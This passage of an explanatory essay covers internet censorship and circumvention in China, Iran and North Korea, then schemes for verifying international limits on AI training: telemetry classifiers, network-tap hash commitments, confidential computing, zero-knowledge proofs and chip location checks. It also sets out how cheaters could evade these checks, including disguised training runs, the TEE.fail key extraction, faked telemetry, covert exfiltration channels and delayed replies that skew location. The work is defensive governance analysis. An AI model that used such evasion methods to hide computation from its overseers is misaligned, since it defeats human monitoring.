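The free access was an 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable service that took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months and consisted of newsletters about foreign news sites, then four quizzes. Students earned $2.50 per quiz for an answer they could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

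Only 55 per cent of the students given uncensored access without encouragement activated it. In the same experiment, 86 per cent of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. The students who actively used the uncensored connection spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly sites such as Google and YouTube. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

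The newsletters had little effect, but the quizzes led students to read more. Students in the encouraged group who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the New York Times site to 5.6 minutes a week, and many kept reading after the payments ended. About 23 per cent of those with access in the encouraged group later paid to renew their access.

Reading the news also changed what they believed. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that newly exposed students were 42 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, trusted the government 21 per cent less and were 64 per cent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students by their combined knowledge and attitudes, the median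 newly exposed student had moved from the 47th percentile to about the 55th.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the lack of interest, since $2.50 was enough to overcome it. The students also seemed willing to speak frankly. When asked directly, 69 per cent said they did not completely trust the central government, about the same share as when the survey method hid individual answers. But they knew that the service logged their browsing, which may have put some off political sites. They were also an unusual group, mostly from one elite university, and nearly a quarter left the study before the final survey.

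The experiment suggests that the firewall could survive a large increase in free access, as long as people weren't given a reason to use that access for news. Students were 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if they had a roommate who read foreign news and knew about it. A simple model based on these results predicted that this spread would be too small to inform the whole student population if only access expanded, but that nearly all students would become informed if every student also received the encouragement.

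### The day China blocked Instagram

The Chinese government gave people such a reason on 29 September 2014, when it suddenly blocked the photo-sharing network Instagram. Protests had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier, and the government apparently wanted to keep pictures of them from spreading. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts measured the effect of the block using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China.

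After China blocked Instagram, the number of sampled users posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, which means 53 per cent got around the block. Overnight, one circumvention app rose from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China. The same software also gave users access to every other blocked site, and the number of new Twitter accounts from China rose more than 600 per cent that day.

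Most of the newcomers were not looking for politics. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed on Twitter belonged to entertainers, athletes and the like. But views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose by about 160,000. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who evade censorship to reach one harmless site gain access to everything else. They estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, though this depends on a guess about how many users tag their posts. They also could not separate Wikipedia readers in China from those elsewhere.

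The two studies are fairly consistent. Chen and Yang offered students a newspaper that most of them had never read, while the Instagram block took away something that people used every day and could not easily replace. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the site has no good substitute and the state rarely punishes evasion. A censor can avoid the first condition by introducing a block gradually. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave people time to move to Chinese alternatives.

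A crisis can also create demand for foreign information without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic had this effect. The government can respond by making evasion harder. Circumvention services reported more disruption within months of the Instagram block, but Hobbs and Roberts could not establish whether the disruption was a reaction to the new users.

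### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts's book *Censored* explains why a filter with so many holes can still work. New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises her three types of censorship. Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading something. Friction makes information take more time or money to get, for example when a page loads slowly or requires special software. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people get distracted or confused.

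Censorship that relies on fear is easy to notice, because people must know about a threat to be afraid of it. Friction is less obvious, because a user may blame a slow page on a bad connection and go elsewhere. Roberts compares friction to a tax, according to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Like a tax on sugar, it leaves the product available but reduces consumption, especially among people who did not want it much in the first place.

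Friction does little to stop people who badly want the information. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says that the government instead uses fear against opinion leaders and journalists. China therefore has a mild policy for the many people who could be dangerous only as a group and a harsh one for the few who could be dangerous alone.

### Cutting the connection

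A government that finds imperfect filtering too risky can disconnect the country from the internet. Iran did so for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and for much longer in 2026. Authorities restricted access in January 2026 in response to mass protests, and the cutoff became nearly total after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. According to Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки*, the monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours, or about 87 days, before service began to return on 26 May, and called the shutdown the longest nationwide one in modern history.

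Iran's near-total internet shutdown worked as a technical measure. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) puts traffic below 1 per cent of its earlier level for most of the period. The same article reports that Bitcoin activity dropped to about 20 per cent of normal when the shutdown began, then recovered to more than 75 per cent before it ended. If this is right, some people could still make transactions, but the data can't identify them. Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that authorities quietly kept full access for elites, so these users may have had official permission.

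The shutdown was expensive for everybody else. At times, people in Tehran paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly a hundred times the normal price. Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, reports losses of more than $6 million a day, or over $500 million for the 87 days. Iranian officials admitted that the shutdown had deepened the country's economic crisis.

When the government relaxed the shutdown, it went back to friction. The Los Angeles Times reports that on 27 May Iran's connectivity (whether devices can get online at all) was at 86 per cent of its earlier level, but data traffic was at only about 40 per cent. A month later, users told Habibinia (*This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, 2026) that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with circumvention tools.

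North Korea has never connected most of its people to the global internet. A small elite can use it, while other citizens with a computer or phone get a closed national network. Engineers who took apart North Korean phones found that the phones use the digital signatures described earlier to stop people from sharing files. Each phone opens only files that carry a government signature or that the same phone created. Smugglers still bring in South Korean films on memory cards, and in surveys of people who have fled the country, large majorities say they had watched foreign video there. People who flee are not typical, so nobody knows the true share. But even a state that has accepted extreme poverty and isolation, and that punishes offenders savagely, has not achieved perfect control.

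### Most people and the one exception

A compliance rate of 95 per cent could be enough for censorship but too low for a rule against dangerous AI training. Suppose that 5 per cent of China's 721 million internet users in 2016, or 36 million people, could get past the firewall. The censorship could still work, because the other 95 per cent would see mostly what the government wanted them to see. Now suppose that 20 organisations have enough hardware for a dangerous AI training run, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule against it. By the same formula as for leaks, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent.

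Friction would also be a poor way to enforce an AI rule. It deters students who can't be bothered to install a free program, but a company or government that wants to train a forbidden model may be ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. China's use of fear against journalists suggests that its censors don't rely on inconvenience to stop determined opponents. The rule's success would depend heavily on whether the prospect of getting caught could deter a single determined cheater.

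But a large AI project needs engineers, chip suppliers, a building and a power company, and most of the people involved have no special wish to break the rule. A supplier who faces extra paperwork and a possible fine may sell to someone else. Friction could therefore hold back a determined violator by making it hard to find willing helpers. A state that owns the suppliers and can order its engineers to keep quiet would have much less trouble.

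China tends to regulate companies rather than individual users, and this approach also applies to monitoring computation. A regulator could require firms that rent out large numbers of chips to know their customers, just as China requires social networks to police their users.

The firewall's rule for random-looking traffic, which is to allow known types and treat the rest as suspect, might work better for monitoring computing than it did for censorship. An error rate of 0.6 per cent produced nearly 10 million false alarms on one university's network. Among, say, 10,000 large data centres, the same rate would produce 60, and inspectors could visit all 60 sites before anyone shut anything down.

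While at war, Iran's government kept its people offline for three months, at great cost, and then gave in. Limits on AI training might have to last for decades, so they could not depend on such a blunt method and would need to leave nearly all ordinary computing alone.

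## Can an outsider tell what a computer is computing?

A regime that limits AI training but leaves other computing alone has to tell the two apart. The argument against monitoring rests on the assumption that this requires reading the data, which encryption can prevent. An older result from computer science seems to make monitoring harder still, because even someone who can read a whole program can't always work out what it will do.

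### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Behaviour here means the output a program gives for each input. The theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "outputs an AI model".

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. (If such a procedure existed, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.) Suppose an inspector had a perfect detector for programs that output an AI model. To find out whether some unrelated program ever finishes, the inspector could write a new program that runs the unrelated one first and then outputs a model. The new program outputs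 a model only if the old one finishes, so the detector could be used to decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and output a model as soon as it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. A perfect detector would have to settle the question.

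The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still establish what particular programs do. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Inspectors also don't have to accept every program. A treaty could allow only software on an approved list, so anyone who wanted to run the strange program about even numbers would have to explain it first.

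Rice's theorem also concerns what a program will do if it can run forever. But an observer can easily find out whether a program finishes within an hour on a given machine by running it for an hour. Many facts about a computation also don't depend on the program. At the rate used earlier, ten thousand H100 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so they cannot finish a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, whatever software they run.

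### Computing on encrypted data

An owner might still try to hide a computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The computer produces an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read.

RSA happens to allow a limited version of this. With the earlier public key of 33 and 3, the number 2 encrypts to 8 and the number 3 to 27. Suppose a customer asks a data centre to multiply 8 and 27. The product is 216, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 33. The customer decrypts 18 with the private key, 7, and gets 6, which is 2 × 3. The data centre did the multiplication on numbers it could not decrypt.

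AI models need addition as well as multiplication, and nobody knew how to allow unlimited amounts of both until Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a method in 2009. He and three colleagues soon published a simpler scheme, which works on single bits. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the customer adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101:

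- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509

To decrypt, the customer divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. The two ciphertexts leave remainders of 7 and 4, so they decrypt to 1 and 0. If the data centre adds them, it gets 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11, so the customer reads 1 + 0 = 1. If it multiplies them, it gets 363,426, which leaves 28, so the customer reads 1 × 0 = 0. These two operations on bits, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, are enough to build any calculation.

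The small even numbers protect the key. Without them, every encrypted 0 would be a multiple of 101, and an eavesdropper could find the key by looking for a common factor. But they also cause errors that grow with each step. If the data centre multiplies its last result by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196, but that is more than 101, so the division leaves 95. The customer sees an odd number and reads 1, although the right answer is 0. Gentry's remedy, called bootstrapping, is to run the decryption procedure in encrypted form repeatedly during a long calculation, each time producing a fresh ciphertext with a small error.

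### What encrypted computing costs

Google's HEIR program converts ordinary AI models into versions that run on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presents four working examples and says that the method's computing overhead is falling fast. In a longer and more candid companion article, Kun (2026) gives the timings. A small model that detects credit card fraud took about 2 seconds on encrypted data, about 4,000 times longer than the 0.5 milliseconds it took on plain data. This was an easy case because the model was small enough not to need bootstrapping, and the timing excluded the network connection and the one-time preparation of keys. The largest example, which detects a spoken command, took 20 minutes.

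Better hardware reduces the slowdown. Kun's colleagues ran another of the examples, a recommendation model, in about half a second on one graphics chip, while the unencrypted version took 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That is only 50 times slower, though a fair test would have run both versions on the same chip. Memory is also a problem, because each user needs a separate set of special keys, which takes up about 40 gigabytes for the biggest examples.

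In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 systems that answer encrypted questions using language models with up to 8 billion weights. They found that encrypted inference was roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems ran a standard model unchanged while keeping the whole question encrypted.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel says its new Heracles chip is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor at seven operations. Both chips were working on encrypted data, so this much-quoted comparison shows how much a special chip speeds up encrypted work, but not how far that work still lags behind an ordinary AI chip working on plain data.

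The review covers inference, but if training had the same 10,000-fold slowdown, ten thousand H100s would do the work of one. A training run that takes them 17 days on plain data would take about 475 years. A developer could not hide a large training run this way unless the slowdown were far smaller.

Homomorphic encryption hides a customer's data from the host, the company that owns the computer. A developer with its own data centre doesn't need this protection, because it has no host to hide from and can keep outsiders away from its data with a locked door. The technique could matter where a government relies on cloud companies to report what their customers do. Even then, the cloud company can count the chips a customer uses and the hours they run, and it normally has the list of operations too, because its machines have to carry them out.

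### Confidential computing and whom it trusts

Companies that want privacy on rented machines mostly use a cheaper method, confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the data but prevents the machine's owner from reading it. The H100's protected mode, described earlier, is an example.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a way to check its signatures.
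2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The customer checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the expected software.
4. The customer and the chip agree on a fresh encryption key, and the customer sends the data. The chip decrypts it only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment.

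Since the chip works on unencrypted data inside the protected area, it loses little speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, thinks this could help with enforcement. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes a rule requiring every use of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and a log. With attestation, an outsider could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that the required software was running.

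The mathematics of the signature is sound, but the customer has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and everyone who handles the signing keys, and that nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine. In October 2025, American researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Kun has colleagues who break such hardware for a living, and writes that the way they talk about it "doesn't inspire confidence".

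These weaknesses matter more under a treaty than in business. A bank that rents a server can assume the cloud company doesn't want to attack it with laboratory tools, but a government cheating on a treaty owns the machines and has years to work on them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone its own government. Inspecting the chips doesn't solve this, because researchers have built sabotaged circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

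### Recognising training from outside

An inspector can also ignore the data and look at the computation's physical effects. When a model answers a question, the chip makes one forward pass through the weights. In training, it also makes a backward pass to work out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. This gives the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. For the same model and text, training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference, and correspondingly more energy.

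*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether this and similar differences reveal training. Nvidia's chips continuously report measurements of their own condition, called telemetry. The researchers recorded nine of these measurements once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data came in and went out. None of them contains weights or training text.

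They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from one in a laptop to the B200, a recent data-centre model. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. They then trained a classifier made up of 400 decision trees on the recordings. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and votes on whether the chip is training a model.

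The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. An operator can reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by changing the confidence threshold for an alarm. The classifier also worked almost perfectly on types of chip absent from its own training data, as long as that data covered the other eight types.

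These results include many runs in which the researchers deliberately disguised the training. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to detect them. A real cheater would try something new, so the more informative tests are those that used a kind of disguise left out of the classifier's training. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent when the cheater had not seen the classifier's inner workings. In the hardest cases, where the cheater had studied the inner workings of the previous version, the new version detected between 43 and 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

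Training spread over several data-centre chips was much harder to hide, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging, since nobody can train a leading model on one chip. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, while a big training run uses thousands. A government with a strong reason to cheat might also find better disguises than the two researchers, who had to work on both hiding the training and detecting it.

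All these figures assume that the telemetry is genuine. This is reasonable when a customer rents the chips, because the cloud company reads the signals and the customer can't change them. But an owner controls the whole machine and could send the inspector a recording of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require that the owner can't alter the readings or feed in false ones, and say that this would take tamper-resistant hardware, signed transmission and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Independent meters would make the readings harder to fake. For 49 of the workloads, they compared the reported power draw with readings from a separate smart plug, and an inspector could similarly put a meter on a data centre's supply cable.

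Telemetry also gives little detail. An inspector might learn that the computers in a building are training a model, but not which model or for what purpose. Cankaya argues that a treaty that allows only approved models or bans particular uses would need more detail than this, and proposes a way to check individual jobs.

### Fingerprints of the traffic

Cankaya's design uses hash commitments, the fingerprints that let a laboratory show later that it has not altered a file. It assumes that the operator of a data centre and the inspector work for hostile governments, that neither trusts the other's chips, and that guards and cameras prevent anyone from rewiring the machines. Recording goes on all the time:

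1. A question for an AI model arrives at a group of servers through an optical cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter copies the light in the cable to a small device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks. It makes no attempt to interpret it, and has no software that anyone could reprogram.
3. The tap sends out only the hashes. Another splitter delivers them to both sides, after the operator's equipment has removed any signal that someone might have hidden in the timing or the light.
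4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the inspector's tap is not smuggling out secrets.
5. The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.

At this point the inspector has a long series of meaningless numbers. They become useful because the operator can no longer change its story. If it claims next month that a certain block of traffic was a customer's question about cooking, it has to produce data with exactly the right hash. The checking can therefore wait:

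1. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends the choice through a one-way link to a sealed room inside the operator's building.
2. The operator supplies the original data for those hashes, together with the model and settings that it claims to have used.
3. At least three computers in the room check that the data match the hashes. The operator trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the last.
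4. Each computer runs the job again and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. Each checks whether the job was allowed, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. The data never leave the building.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the inspection. If the job gives a different result the second time, or if the computers produce different results, somebody has to investigate. The draft leaves open the difficult question of how to distinguish a fault from deliberate fraud.

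The design avoids the need to trust complicated chips where possible. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, because it is little more than two strands of glass fused together. Rerunning a large model requires a fast AI chip, which might be sabotaged. The inspector's own simple device therefore gives that chip only the inputs and withholds the operator's claimed result, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

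An inspector needs to check only a small sample of the recorded jobs. The formula for leaks among many keyholders applies here too, but this time it works in the inspector's favour. If 1 per cent of the jobs are illegal, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are illegal, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed is the same whether the data centre handled a million jobs or ten billion.

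### Work that leaves no record

Checking the recorded jobs doesn't show that the machines did nothing else. A chip could work on a secret model between questions and send nothing through the cable until much later. The operator would still have to get the result out of the building, and the design is meant to make this slow.

Someone might bypass the tap by sending faint radio signals or varying the current in a power line. Cankaya doubts that anyone can stop such leaks completely, but thinks that filters and jammers could hold them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. Limiting bandwidth protects weights from theft for the same reason. It works less well against a secret model that stays inside, because one kilobit per second can carry about 30 tokens of text per second, which is faster than people read.

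The operator could also hide information in the legitimate answers, for example by choosing between two equally good words. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure how well an allowed computation predicts each answer. If the computation predicts every word, the operator could not have hidden anything in the choice of words.

Another check relies on how quickly a machine can answer. The inspector fills the machine's memory with random data, then requests pieces from unpredictable locations and measures how long each reply takes. If the memory is full of the inspector's data, it has no room for a secret model. A cheater could store the random data on another machine and fetch each piece on demand, but this takes one or two microseconds over a fast network, while the machine's own memory responds in 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds. Cankaya says nobody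 has yet shown that an inspector can reliably measure this difference between two servers from the network.

Nobody has built the whole system either, though its parts have precedents. Stock exchanges already tap and record their traffic, and arms inspectors have tested sealed computers that measure a nuclear warhead and reveal only whether it passes. The system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but this is still only a target. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford that considers a similar plan, judges that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It expects severe political obstacles to monitoring AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

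### Does a computation come out the same twice?

Running a job again proves little if an honest operator can get a different result. AI chips round their numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A chip performs thousands of additions at once, and the order in which it combines the results can depend on which finish first.

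Critics of Cankaya's draft have objected that exact repetition depends on the entire system. One component that varies is enough to prevent it, much of the software belongs to companies that don't reveal how it works, and any update may break what worked before. Making everything repeatable would slow down honest and dishonest work alike, giving developers a reason to move to computers outside the scheme.

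For inference, this objection seems to be mostly wrong. Cankaya replies that common inference software already gives the same result each time under the same conditions. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many questions it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Cankaya used this information to reproduce, on a different kind of processor, the exact rounding errors of a model with 4 billion weights. One of the critics accepted the point for inference but maintained that training is harder, because each step starts from the result of all the steps before it. This seems to mean that an inspector can't check step 50,000 without repeating the first 49,999.

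*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, offers a way round this. The developer stores the weights as training proceeds, so an inspector can start from any stored set and check only the next step. For a model with 405 billion weights, each set takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 sets take up 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. Storing the weights from every step of a long run would take far more space, so for older steps the developer would keep occasional sets and recompute the ones in between.

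Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also report that making every operation repeatable slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. On a $100 million training run, that would cost between $1.6 million and $8.2 million, which is expensive but far from prohibitive. Repeatability is a bigger problem for a common technique in which several chips share the work of each layer of the model, because the available repeatable settings cut the data rate between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers think specially written software could avoid most of this loss, but they have not yet shown it.

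Cankaya would start with inference and rely on examining finished models until someone solves the problem for training. This approach would leave a serious gap in a treaty whose main purpose is to limit training. Until then, inspectors would have to use telemetry, power meters and chip counts to judge how much training was going on.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The sealed room is the most delicate part of the plan, because that is where a machine trusted by the inspector handles the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could make the room unnecessary, because it shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

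In the earlier key exchange, Alice chose the secret number 6 and published 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. She can now convince Bob that she knows the secret without revealing it.

1. Alice picks a fresh random number, say 3, and sends Bob the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. Bob tosses a coin. On heads he asks for the random number. On tails he asks for the sum of the random number and the secret.
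3. On heads Alice answers 3, and Bob checks that 5³ leaves 10. On tails she answers 9, and he checks that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

Someone without the secret can prepare a good answer to either question but not to both, and so fails half the time. After 20 rounds, an impostor's chance of passing is about one in a million. Bob learns nothing about the 6, because he sees either a random number or a sum that a random number has disguised. (Alice subtracts 22 from any sum that reaches 22, so that large sums don't give hints.)

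Cryptographers have extended this idea from one secret number to whole computations. A developer could prove that a model with a certain hash produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. However, these proofs take a lot of computation. An early system called ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one answer from a model with 81 million weights. A later one, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text.

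Proving every answer would be impractical for the developer, but random checks need few proofs. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip produces about 108 a day, and 100 chips produce almost 11,000. If all of them pass, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the day's answers came from something other than the declared model. A data centre with 200,000 chips would have to set aside 0.05 per cent of them for this. Larger models need longer proofs. Published systems handle models of up to about 13 billion weights, and leading models are now many times larger.

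Proving training is further from being practical. The best published system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, a light form of training that adjusts a finished model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a full training run would cost roughly 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Existing systems also calculate with whole numbers, without the chip's rounding, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

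Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can avoid both problems. In their plan, the developer commits to the model's design, starting weights and data before training, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. A network tap independently records the traffic between machines. When the inspector challenges a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary chips and proves only that random samples of the arithmetic, including the rounding, are correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the plan would slow training by less than 10 per cent and that a working prototype would take about 36 months.

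They have not built it, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would also leave out training across several data centres, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), and models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Many leading developers now rely on the last two. Three years is optimistic for research with that many gaps, although they expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. Any of these proofs would cover only the computations that a developer had declared, on machines that the inspector knew about.

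## Can every computer that matters be found?

Checks on declared machines achieve little if a government can train a forbidden model on machines it never declared. Inspectors can ignore phones and laptops, which are far too slow for a large training run. They mainly need to find places that hold many AI chips.

Gaming cards are a borderline case. A top card does roughly a sixth of an H100's arithmetic, so 60,000 cards could in theory replace 10,000 H100s. But gaming cards have less memory and exchange data more slowly than H100s, and a purchase that large would be easy to notice.

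### Few factories and a lot of heat

AI chips are much harder to make in secret than to use in secret. A MIRI researcher lists the production bottlenecks in a post about covert AI projects. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines these plants need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips use. Inspectors could put cameras in the plants, count the components at each stage and check that defective ones are destroyed. The researcher expects these measures to account for effectively all new chips.

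China is the main exception, because it is building its own supply chain. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column that opposes new export rules. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese plants too.

A working AI data centre is also easy to spot. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 12,000 American homes, and all that power ends up as heat. Removing it usually takes rows of large fans or cooling towers, which satellites can photograph. The power company knows who ordered the connection.

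A government could hide a data centre's power use by putting the chips next to an aluminium smelter, which may itself draw several hundred megawatts, or in a tunnel with its own power station. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect secret data centres to be hard to detect and recommend tracking the chips instead. Inspectors would count the existing chips once, using owners' reports and site visits, then follow the new ones from the factory.

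Finding these computers means accounting for their chips, and even a small percentage error can leave out many of them. If factories have made the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors can account for 97.5 per cent of them, the equivalent of half a million H100s remains unaccounted for. Old chips are a bigger problem than new ones because nobody was keeping a register when they were sold.

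### Timing a reply

An inspector can also ask a chip where it is. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do this, since its signals often don't get into data centres and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends timing the chip's replies:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
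2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.

Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. We divide by 2 because the signal has to go both ways. Light covers 300 km per millisecond, so a reply after 12 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,800 km.

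This method is called distance bounding. Shmatikov and Wang credit a radio version of it to Brands and Chaum in 1993 in *Secure Verification of Location Claims with Simultaneous Distance Modification*. A chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't send it early, because the chip can't sign a random number it has not yet received. This stops a smuggler from making a chip in Shanghai seem closer to Japan than it is.

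IAPS illustrates this with real network delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. Light travels through fibre at 200 km per millisecond, so the Tokyo chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so that chip could be up to 4,848 km away. The second result gives the inspector a reason to ask where the chip is, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

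The calculation assumes that the signal went through fibre. A smuggler who sent it by radio or laser through the air could beat the fibre limit, so a cautious inspector would use the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond. The maximum possible distance between Osaka and the chip that really is in Tokyo then grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the inspector narrowly fails to rule out that the chip is in Shanghai. IAPS tried this stricter test on real delays and thinks it may fail chips that are where they should be more than half the time.

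More landmarks would fix much of this. If a server in the same city gets a reply from the chip within one millisecond, the chip is within 150 km of the server, whatever route the signal took. Without a nearby server, delay is a poor guide to distance on the internet. IAPS found that a signal's round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

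Proving that a chip is in one particular place is harder than proving it is not in China. Reply times to several landmarks each give a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap, but its owner can distort the circles by delaying some replies more than others. In a 2010 experiment cited by IAPS, such delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Shmatikov and Wang avoid the problem for radio devices by having the device broadcast a single reply to all the landmarks, so any delay affects every measurement equally. They show that with four landmarks at the corners of a rectangle, no false location fits all the measurements. But a chip on the internet answers each landmark separately, so its owner can choose each delay.

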